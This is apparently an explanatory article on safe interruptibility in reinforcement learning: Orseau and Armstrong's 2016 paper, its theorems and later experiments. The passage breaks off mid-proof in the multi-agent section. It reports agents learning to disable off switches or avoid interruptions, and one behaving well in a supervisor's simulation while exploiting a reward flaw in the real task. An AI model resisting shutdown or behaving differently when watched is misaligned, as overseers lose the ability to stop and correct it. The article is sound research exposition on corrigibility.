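# Safely Interruptible Agents: Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper and the work that followed

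## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safely interruptible?

A learning agent is safely interruptible if overseers can repeatedly override it while it is still learning its task, without any lasting effect on what it learns. In particular, it learns neither to avoid the overrides nor to seek them out. Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defined this property in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which they presented in June 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has the property, and that Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, lacks it but can gain it with a small change.

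Both algorithms belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and what it is carrying. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. Designers write the reward function rather than the policy, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

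"Over time" needs a definition, because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, one for each state-action pair. A Q-value is the learned estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state.

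An agent acts greedily if it always picks the action with the highest Q-value. An agent that only acts greedily learns poorly, because its initial Q-values are guesses and it may never retry an action that did badly the first time. It therefore has to explore, and a common method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and acts greedily otherwise. The standard convergence proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while ε shrinks towards zero.

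An exploring agent sometimes takes actions that its own Q-values rate as worse, and algorithms differ in whether the values they learn reflect this. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions. Off-policy algorithms learn the value of a different policy, typically the greedy one, from the behaviour of an agent that does not always follow it. For example, suppose a robot is learning to walk along a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. With on-policy learning, falls caused by random steps lower the value of the cliff path, so the robot learns to walk further inland. Off-policy learning values the path as if the robot will stop taking random steps.

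### The robot and the rain

Orseau and Armstrong introduce their problem with a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, which earns nothing by itself, and carry a box in for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, and the robot gets 0. The learning algorithm treats the rain and the person's intervention as part of what happens outdoors. The robot therefore has more incentive to stay in and sort boxes, even though the reward function hasn't changed and the owners don't want it to carry less.

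Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the distortion comes entirely from the human interventions. In the warehouse example, the distortion is only a nuisance. It is more serious when an agent expects reward from a harmful course of action that a stop button would interrupt, because the agent can then expect more reward from disabling the button.

Deleting every interrupted episode from the training data does not stop interruptions from biasing what the agent learns. A short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives a counterexample. In the start state, the true value of action b is γ/2 and that of action a is γ/3. Action a leads to a state from which the agent may pass either to a dangerous state or to a harmless, rewarding one. If the overseers interrupt every visit to the dangerous state and discard the episode, the remaining data for action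 a include only passages to the harmless state. The estimated value of a then doubles to 2γ/3, and the agent switches to a, which leads it towards the state where it gets interrupted.

Armstrong had been working on a related problem for some years. *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person's finger on the detonator. If the AI's utility function, the numerical score it maximises, gives its own destruction a low score, the AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the function so that the expected score is the same whether or not the explosives go off, which means the AI gains nothing by seizing the detonator. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) extends the idea to agents whose designers replace one utility function with another. At the switch, the agent receives a compensatory reward equal to what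 it could have expected under the old function minus what it can expect under the new one.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, applied this kind of correction to a shutdown button and found that it can give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the corrected agent ranks its actions by their expected value given that the button stays unpressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this action at 10 and builds the arm.

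In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016), a short note posted while the paper was under review, Armstrong described the aim of this earlier work as safe value change and that of the 2016 paper as safe policy change. The overseers leave the agent's goals as they are and temporarily take over its behaviour. They may do so repeatedly, whereas compensatory rewards, as Orseau and Armstrong describe them, are a remedy for the bias from a single interruption.

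### Moving the interruption inside the agent

Orseau and Armstrong's central idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. In the warehouse story, a shutdown is an event in the environment, and learning algorithms are designed to pick up regularities in the environment. In the paper's model, the environment stays the same and the agent's observations stay truthful. For a few steps, another source supplies the agent's actions, and the learning algorithm processes them as if the agent had chosen them.

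Three components specify an interruption scheme. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which says whether the situation calls for an interruption. It might return 1 when sensors place the robot at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a particular signal by remote control. The interruption policy, written π^INT, is the behaviour that the scheme imposes, such as stopping or stepping back from the edge. And θ is the probability that the agent obeys once an interruption is called for. If π is the base policy, meaning what the agent would do if left alone, then the interruptible policy picks action a after history h with probability

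$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t\,I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t\,I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose the robot is at the cliff edge, so I = 1, and θ is 0.9. The interruption policy always steps back, while the base policy would step back only one time in five. The robot then steps back with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. Away from the cliff, I = 0, so the first term is zero and the robot follows only the base policy.

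θ is the chance that the agent responds to the button when it is already pressed. Orseau and Armstrong devote a remark to warning against reading θ as the chance that somebody presses the button. θ is part of the agent, and the designers set its value.

The reformulation covers only interruptions that the designers can express as actions of the agent, such as a robot driving itself indoors under an interruption policy. If a person carries the robot indoors instead, the person changes what happens after the robot's actions. The interruption is then part of the environment again, which the reformulation was meant to avoid.

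### The definition

Applying the formula above makes any policy interruptible. Whether it is *safely* interruptible depends on what the agent learns while it is being interrupted. However often it has been interrupted, the agent should come to act optimally as if it will never be interrupted again. It can do this without believing that interruptions will stop. Armstrong had already argued in 2015 against making a powerful AI believe that nobody will ever press its off button, since wrong beliefs may have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later used the term "effective disbelief" for behaving as if a given event could never happen.

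Orseau and Armstrong needed a definition of "optimally" that still makes sense where mistakes can be permanent, and they took one from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). After the learner has run until time t, the definition compares the value of continuing with the learner's policy to the value of switching to the best possible policy for that environment. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference shrinks to zero as t grows, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the running average of the difference shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

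Safe interruptibility applies this test to the base policy, along a history that the interrupted agent produced. Write $V^{A,B}_{\mu,t}$ for the value of following policy B in environment μ from time t onwards, after policy A has generated everything before t, and write $\pi^{\mu}$ for the optimal policy in μ. A base policy π is strongly safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there exists a sequence θ_t that tends to 1 and for which, with probability 1,

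$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Bigl[V^{\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi),\,\pi^{\mu}}_{\mu,t}-V^{\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi),\,\pi}_{\mu,t}\Bigr]=0$$

in every environment μ of the class under study. For the weak version, put the average of the bracket over the first t steps in place of the bracket itself.

The definition requires the guarantee to hold wherever the overseers choose to interrupt and whatever behaviour they impose, however foolish. But the designers may choose a different θ_t for each case, as long as it converges to 1. Neither value in the bracket includes future interruptions, so the reward the agent loses by being interrupted never counts against it.

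In another respect, the definition is lenient. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters a "hell" state it can never leave counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Safe interruptibility is lenient in the same way, so an interruption policy that traps the robot at the bottom of a pit does not violate the definition. Orseau and Armstrong rule this out in their results on Q-learning and Sarsa by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other.

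### A two-state example

A very small environment shows why ordinary reward maximisation fails the test. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves it in the first. In the second state, action a again gives 1, but the scheme calls for an interruption there, and an agent that obeys must take action b, which gives 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

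Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take action a. This earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, while staying put with b earns a total of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now let θ be 0.5 or more. An agent that still tries to take a every time earns 1 on the first step. On the second it earns 1 only if it ignores the interruption, which at θ = 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If nobody interrupts again, all later steps add 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The total is 1.75, and the true value must be lower because more interruptions will come, so b, at 1.8, is now the better choice. For any fixed θ the same sum is 2 − θ/2, so b is better whenever θ is above 0.4.

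An agent that maximises reward given the interruptions therefore stays in the first state and takes b for ever, so it never enters the second state and is never interrupted. It fails the definition, even though an overseer who counts interruptions would think it was behaving excellently. From the first state, the optimal policy is worth 2 and the learned base policy is worth 1.8. This gap of 0.2 is the same at every step, so it does not average out and the agent fails even the weak standard, which is Orseau and Armstrong's Theorem 8.

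Their Theorem 7 is the counterpart to this result. It states that the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task is safely interruptible under any interruption scheme. The proof takes one line, because the definition then compares a policy with itself. In the example, this policy keeps entering the second state and losing its reward there, so it collects less than 1.75 when 1.8 was available. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to give up reward that it could have gained by avoiding its overseers' interruptions.

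If designers already had the optimal policy, then, they could simply add the interruptions afterwards. The problem is harder when an agent is interrupted while it is still learning, or when it never stops learning because its surroundings keep changing. Such an agent has to learn that a is the right action in the first state even though, in its experience, taking a keeps turning out badly. Whether it can depends on which policy's value the algorithm estimates, and off-policy Q-learning and on-policy Sarsa differ in this respect.

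### Why the agent must sometimes disobey

θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly enough for the agent to explore enough along the way. If θ were 1 from the start, the agent would always obey interruptions. Then, if every visit to a state triggered an interruption and the interruption policy always stepped back, the agent would never learn what the other actions in that state lead to. Its Q-values for them would stay at their initial guesses, and no convergence proof would apply.

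How slowly is the subject of Proposition 11, which offers two schedules for an ε-greedy agent. The constants c and c′ can take any value above 0 and up to 1. One schedule counts the visits to each state separately. After n visits to a state,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The other uses only the overall clock, once t is large enough for the results to be probabilities:

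$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\log t},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\log t}.$$

Under the visit-counting schedule, an agent in a state that always calls for interruption tries a neglected action only if it ignores the interruption (probability 1 − θ = c′/√n), explores (probability ε = c/√n), and draws that action from the m available (probability 1/m). The product is cc′/(mn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries the action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each fell like 1/n, the product would fall like 1/n², which has a finite sum, and the agent would eventually stop trying the action.

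The clock-based schedule has to be slower because its proof relies on less likely events. The agent must complete a whole run of exploratory steps, long enough to reach any state from any other, without obeying an interruption. The probability of such a run is a power of 1/log t. Any power of log t grows more slowly than t, so these runs also keep happening forever.

Orseau and Armstrong don't calculate how much this reduces obedience, so the shares below are calculated from their formulas, assuming c′ = 1 and natural logarithms. The last column is for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. With that agent's original, sparser exploration, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t). Orseau and Armstrong found this too slow, so they made the agent explore more often, which allowed a schedule like 1 − 1/log t.

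| Steps (or visits to the state) | Still ignored, θ = 1 − 1/√n | Still ignored, θ = 1 − 1/log t | Still ignored, θ = 1 − 1/log(log t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 14% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 7% | 38% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.003% | 5% | 33% |

After a million steps on the clock-based schedule, the agent still ignores about 7% of the interruptions called for. Reducing that to 1% takes e^100 steps, roughly 3 followed by 43 zeros. This may be tolerable for a robot sorting boxes, but not for an emergency stop. The failures are also most frequent early on, when the agent has learned least and is most likely to need stopping.

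A smaller c′ makes the agent obey more interruptions but learn more slowly. With c′ = 0.1 the 7% becomes 0.7%, and the guarantee in the limit still holds because the proposition covers any positive c′. For example, under the visit-counting schedule with c = c′ = 1, four actions, and a state that always triggers an interruption, the agent ignores about 2,000 interruptions over a million visits. In that time it tries any particular neglected action between three and four times. With c′ = 0.1 it would probably not try the action even once. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee of convergence.

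## Why does Q-learning pass the test and Sarsa fail, and do experiments agree?

Q-learning and Sarsa differ in one term of their update rules. After each step, both algorithms compute a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They then move the Q-value of the last action a fraction α of the way towards that target, where α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Q-learning applies

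$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

and Sarsa applies

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′. If an interruption in s′ changes that action, it changes Sarsa's target. Q-learning's target contains the highest Q-value in s′, whatever the agent then does there.

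### One update in the two-state example

The two-state environment described earlier illustrates the effect with numbers, which are calculated from the update rules and don't appear in the 2016 paper. Suppose the agent already has the correct Q-values for the uninterrupted task, in which both states are worth 2. In the first state, action a is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and action b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In the second state, action b, which the interruption imposes, is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

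The agent now takes a in the first state, arrives in the second and obeys an interruption. Q-learning's target for a is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the Q-value doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is below b's Q-value of 1.9. With α = 0.1 and the other Q-values unchanged, one update lowers the Q-value of a from 2 to 1.95, and the third in a row takes it below 1.9. The greedy choice is then b, and the agent stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. As θ approaches 1, Sarsa's values in the first state settle at 1.8 for b and at most 1.45 for a.

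Q-learning does learn from the interruption. When the agent takes b in the second state, the algorithm updates the entry for b in that state toward the correct target, 1. The interruption affects which entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values they converge to.

### The three theorems

Orseau and Armstrong prove their results under the usual assumptions for this kind of algorithm. There must be finitely many states and actions, rewards must be bounded, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity, so that the algorithm can correct any initial guess, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies out. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both conditions. The two positive results also require endless exploration, which the θ schedules ensure, and a base policy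 that becomes greedy in the limit.

Theorem 14 states that Q-learning is then safely interruptible in the strong sense. A convergence result from the 1990s guarantees that Q-learning finds the optimal Q-values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, however its actions are chosen, so it can still learn these values when interruptions determine some of the actions. The base policy eventually becomes greedy with respect to the optimal Q-values, which makes it optimal.

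Theorem 15 states that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. Its Q-values converge too, but to the solution of a different equation, in which the value of arriving in state s′ is

$$\theta\,I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr]+\bigl(1-\theta\,I(s')\bigr)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The first term comes from the interruptions, and it grows as θ rises to 1. Random exploration also lowers Sarsa's values, but that effect fades as ε shrinks, so Sarsa would reach the optimum without the interruption term. The proof then finishes with the two-state environment.

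The repair, Safe-Sarsa, changes only how the algorithm picks a′. It draws a fresh action from the base policy and uses that action's Q-value, instead of using the action the agent took in s′. The agent never has to carry out the drawn action. In the example, the base policy picks a in the second state except when it explores, so with ε = 0.1 the average target is 1.975 instead of 1.5, and it approaches 2 as ε falls. By Theorem 17, Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense. It makes the same update that ordinary Sarsa would make without interruptions, so its Q-values converge to the same limit whatever θ is.

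### The off-switch gridworld

The contrast between on-policy and off-policy learning was the first of these predictions to be tested with neural networks. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments that each isolate one safety problem. In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, for up to 100 steps. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. An interrupted episode therefore scores about −100. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button, and the highest-scoring policy does so.

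"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two agents, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. Each ran for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds. The paper excluded the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C's performance occasionally collapsed. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not.

Rainbow's result depended on recording the action the agent executed rather than the one it chose, and Leike and colleagues had to modify their code to do this. When the agent tried to move left and the interruption made it move up into a wall, the algorithm had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", its data would have shown that moving left from that cell sometimes leaves the agent stuck for the rest of the episode. The interruption would then have looked like a feature of the environment, and Q-learning is very good at learning to avoid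 such features.

They also switched off one of Rainbow's standard components, which adds up the rewards from several consecutive steps before using a Q-value. Those rewards come from the actions the agent actually took, so the component makes learning partly on-policy. An off-policy algorithm in its usual configuration may therefore lack the property that Theorem 14 proves for its textbook version. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. Rainbow's behaviour is evidence that the idea carries over to them, but only from one very small world.

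### A Q-learner that disabled its button

An experiment from the same year seems to contradict Theorem 14. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained an ordinary tabular Q-learner on a grid where it earned 10 per step in one cell and lost 1 per step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a red button, which drove the agent away from the rewarding cell by remote control. Once the person released the button, the agent had to walk back. The agent could also go to the button and disable it.

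Over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, the agent learned to disable the button. It scored 9,945 per trial, against 9,967 for an agent that was never interrupted, because it took a detour to disable the button. An agent that was interrupted only after training did not disable the button and scored 5,655.

Theorem 14 doesn't apply if the override reaches the learner as a change in its environment, which is probably what happened here, judging by Riedl and Harrison's description of the set-up. Remote control moved the agent to another cell. If the algorithm attributed that move to the action the agent had selected, it would have learned that staying in the rewarding cell sometimes moves the agent out of it. Disabling the button is the best policy in such an environment, and Q-learning found it. The same problem arises when a person carries the warehouse robot indoors.

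Their remedy was to feed the learner simulated data while the button is down. The robot's sensors and motors are disconnected from the learning algorithm, which receives observations and rewards from a virtual copy of the task instead. By the end of the interruption, the real robot may be far from the virtual one's position. Before the algorithm reconnects, a frozen copy of the policy therefore steers the real robot to a state with the highest reward seen so far, while learning continues in the virtual task. With this scheme the agent left the button alone and registered the full 9,967, although it physically spent 263 steps under remote control or on the way back.

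Without the gradual handover, the agent scored 9,758 and still didn't disable the button. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the version without the handover disabled it every time, while the full version did not. They have no proof that the full version always works. The full version also needs a simulation that produces data the learner cannot distinguish from real data, which is easy on a grid but hard for a robot with cameras.

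Their paper misdescribes the 2016 result. It presents Orseau and Armstrong's method as a modification of Q-learning that adds a parameter to the update equation and blocks rewards received after an interruption from affecting earlier Q-values. Orseau and Armstrong leave the Q-learning update unchanged, and θ affects only which actions the agent takes. They modify Sarsa instead.

### The objective decides

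If recording "left" instead of "up" can reverse the outcome, knowing whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is not enough to predict that outcome. Langlois and Everitt (2021) gave a more general account in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add a function to the standard model of an environment that takes the agent's policy and current state and returns the probabilities of the actions actually executed. This function can represent interruptions, as well as a safety constraint, a faulty motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to let the agent act.

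In this model, the important property of an algorithm is the equation that its final policy satisfies. Q-learning converges to a solution of the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The function that modifies actions does not appear in that equation, so the solution is the optimal policy for the unmodified task. This extends Theorem 14 from interruptions to any modification of the agent's actions, provided that the agent still tries everything infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that ordinary ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees that it will.

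Whether Sarsa accounts for modifications depends on where a′ comes from. Their "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action. It may not converge, but if it does, its values account for future modifications. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, account for every modification, including those of the current action.

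Langlois and Everitt count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy and conclude that the on-policy/off-policy divide does not predict how an algorithm responds to overrides. The label is debatable, because during an interruption Virtual Sarsa learns the value of a policy that the agent is not following, which is the usual definition of off-policy learning. But their conclusion also rests on Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are both on-policy and respond differently to some overrides.

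They tested the four algorithms on slightly altered versions of two of the 2017 gridworlds. One was the off-switch environment. In the other, the agent can get a small bonus by picking up a flask of whisky on its way to the goal, but most of its actions are then random and it struggles to reach the goal.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
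|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all; they compare the total reward of whole policies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly. The ones that leave the off switch alone ignore any difference between the action they select and the action that happens, so they also ignore the damage they do to themselves by drinking. A designer who knows in advance which overrides are legitimate can avoid this trade-off by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the executed action during interruptions and the intended action after the whisky, Q-learning ignores the interruptions and learns to avoid the whisky.

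In the off-switch runs, a learning rate of 1/n satisfied the assumptions of the convergence proofs, but it made the algorithms extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption is, even on this small grid. Langlois and Everitt instead used a fixed rate of 0.1, which violates those assumptions because its squares do not have a finite sum. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, and individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability from the fixed rate.

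In a third environment, the reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. A supervisor first tests the policy in a simulation, and aborts the real attempt if the agent exploits the flaw there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them and they scored badly. Empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

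### Policy-gradient learners

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. These algorithms adjust the policy directly rather than deriving it from a table of Q-values. The most widely used are policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A2C, a policy-gradient method, failed in the off-switch environment.

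Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment's override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning put all its probability on the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of any algorithm tested. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, and this kind of override is in any case very unlike a stop button.

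Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* that the usual way to train such a method under overrides is to leave the overridden steps out of the policy update. The agent didn't choose those actions, so it should get neither credit nor blame for them. They wanted their agent to learn from a supervisor's corrections, so they chose an off-policy algorithm instead. They prove that it still converges to the optimal policy if the agent does at least as well with the supervisor's interventions as without them, a condition that isn't part of safe interruptibility.

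Leaving out the overridden steps is probably not enough to make a policy-gradient method safely interruptible. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, used this approach to train simulated drones with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than a second network, the critic, predicted. They trained the critic on all steps, including the overridden ones. In the two-state example, such a critic would learn that the second state is worth little, because an interruption follows there. The agent itself chose the step into that state, so the step still counts in the policy update, which would make action a less likely, as in Sarsa. This is an inference from the update rule, and Conrad and colleagues did not test whether their drones learned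 to avoid overrides. By analogy with Safe-Sarsa, fixing the problem would require a critic that estimates the value of the base policy.

Conrad and colleagues instead measured how well a drone flies after it gets control back. Up to half of the training flights included an override of 5 to 20 steps. The drones had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft using patchy sensor data, which required a network with memory. In tests, drones with a standard network crashed after the handover in 15% of the flights that would not have crashed without an override. Part of the cause was the memory that the network had built up while something else was steering. When the researchers copied that memory into an otherwise undisturbed flight, collisions rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory at the handover made the results worse.

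Networks that received both a signal marking each overridden step and the action they had proposed crashed after the handover in only 4–6% of cases. Theorem 14 assumes that the agent can observe the full state. Such an agent needs no memory, so an interruption leaves nothing behind to confuse it. For an agent with a memory, information about an interruption can be useful, even if the agent's goals should not depend on the interruption.

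Engineers now often deliberately train agents to avoid overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It shows that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether designers treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. This differs from Orseau and Armstrong's result because both kinds of training seek the best performance with the filter in place, rather than the best policy for the task without it. Designers often add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which encourages the agent to choose actions that don't need correcting.

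This is reasonable when every override marks a real mistake, but the agent may not be able to learn from the overrides what to do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, consider agents whose only reward is −1 for each emergency stop. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an existing method that only minimises stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. An agent trained with their method, which also keeps it close to an earlier policy with some knowledge of the task, landed successfully. Their method is off-policy, like Q-learning, but that doesn't keep the stops from influencing what the agent learns, because they are part of the reward.

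## What changes when several agents learn together?

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the others, so it can learn from interruptions to another agent. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot overtake. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses a little for getting too close to the car ahead. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

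Adam, however, often takes over his car and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore collects more reward by tailgating, since the penalty for being too close is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake because Bob's car is too close.

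Adam's car still obeys him whenever he takes over, and nobody ever interrupts Bob's car. Running Q-learning separately in each car would not help, even though Q-learning is safely interruptible for a single agent. Adam's braking is part of the environment for Bob's car, just as the person who carried the warehouse robot indoors was part of the robot's environment. A malicious passenger could use the same effect to teach bad habits to the car behind.

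### A definition that does not need an optimum

The 2016 definition requires the base policy to become optimal for the uninterrupted task. With several learners, no agent has an optimal policy independent of the others, because the best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, and both cars' policies keep changing. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to reach one, even in simple games.

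El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at the individual learning steps instead of the final policy. They call a group of agents dynamically safely interruptible if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy. First, some sequence θ that rises to 1 must still let the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, θ must not affect how the Q-values change:

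$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=Q\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\bigr)=P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=Q\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\bigr).$$

Here m is the number of agents, Q^(i) is agent i's table of Q-values, and a_t is the action that the agent records. Given an agent's current Q-values, the state it was in and the action it just took there, the probabilities for its next Q-values must be the same whether the agents obey interruptions rarely or almost always. Interruptions therefore cannot make the Q-values settle at a point where they could not also have settled without interruptions.

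The machine-learning conference NIPS published the paper's reviews alongside it (2017), and one reviewer asked whether either definition implies the other. Neither does. An agent that explores forever but never changes its Q-values meets both new conditions, but it learns nothing and so fails the 2016 definition. Conversely, if a programmer adds an error proportional to 1 − θ to each Q-learning target, the updates depend on θ, which breaks the second condition. But the error vanishes as θ approaches 1, so a single agent still learns the optimal policy.

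To check the second condition in practice, El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if its update formula does not use θ and its recorded data do not depend on θ once the state, the Q-values and the actions of all agents are given. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa is not, because its data include the next action, which an interruption may have determined. Safe-Sarsa is neutral because it draws that action from the base policy.

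### Agents that observe every action

A joint action learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of actions the group can take in a state. Bob's car would have one Q-value for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on. So after every step, each agent must see what all the others did.

By Theorem 2, joint action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if their learning rule is neutral and they explore enough. The rewards and next state depend only on the current state and the joint action. θ affects which joint action the agents take, but once they have recorded that action, θ gives no further information about the outcome. A neutral rule therefore produces the same updates with the same probabilities, whatever θ is.

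The theorem covers what the agents learn, but not how they choose actions. In a cooperative task with a single best joint action, each agent can play its part. Otherwise, Bob's car may have to predict what Adam's car will do. If it predicts from past behaviour, Adam's manual braking again influences the choices of Bob's car, even though the Q-values are unaffected. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the second condition to every quantity the policy depends on. For competitive tasks they point to existing neutral rules such as Nash-Q, but these require each agent to know the others' Q-values.

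Joint tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 4^10 joint actions, more than a million, in every state. An agent that records only its own action needs four entries per state.

### Agents that observe only their own actions

Independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that independent Q-learners are not dynamically safely interruptible, using a game with only one state. Agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The discount factor is 0, so a Q-value estimates only the immediate reward. The scheme calls for interrupting both agents at every step, with interruption policies that force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1.

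Suppose b's Q-values currently favour 1. When a takes action 0, it earns the reward only if b also takes 0. For that, b must ignore the interruption (probability 1 − θ), explore (probability ε) and draw 0 from its two actions (probability 1/2). The chance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta),$$

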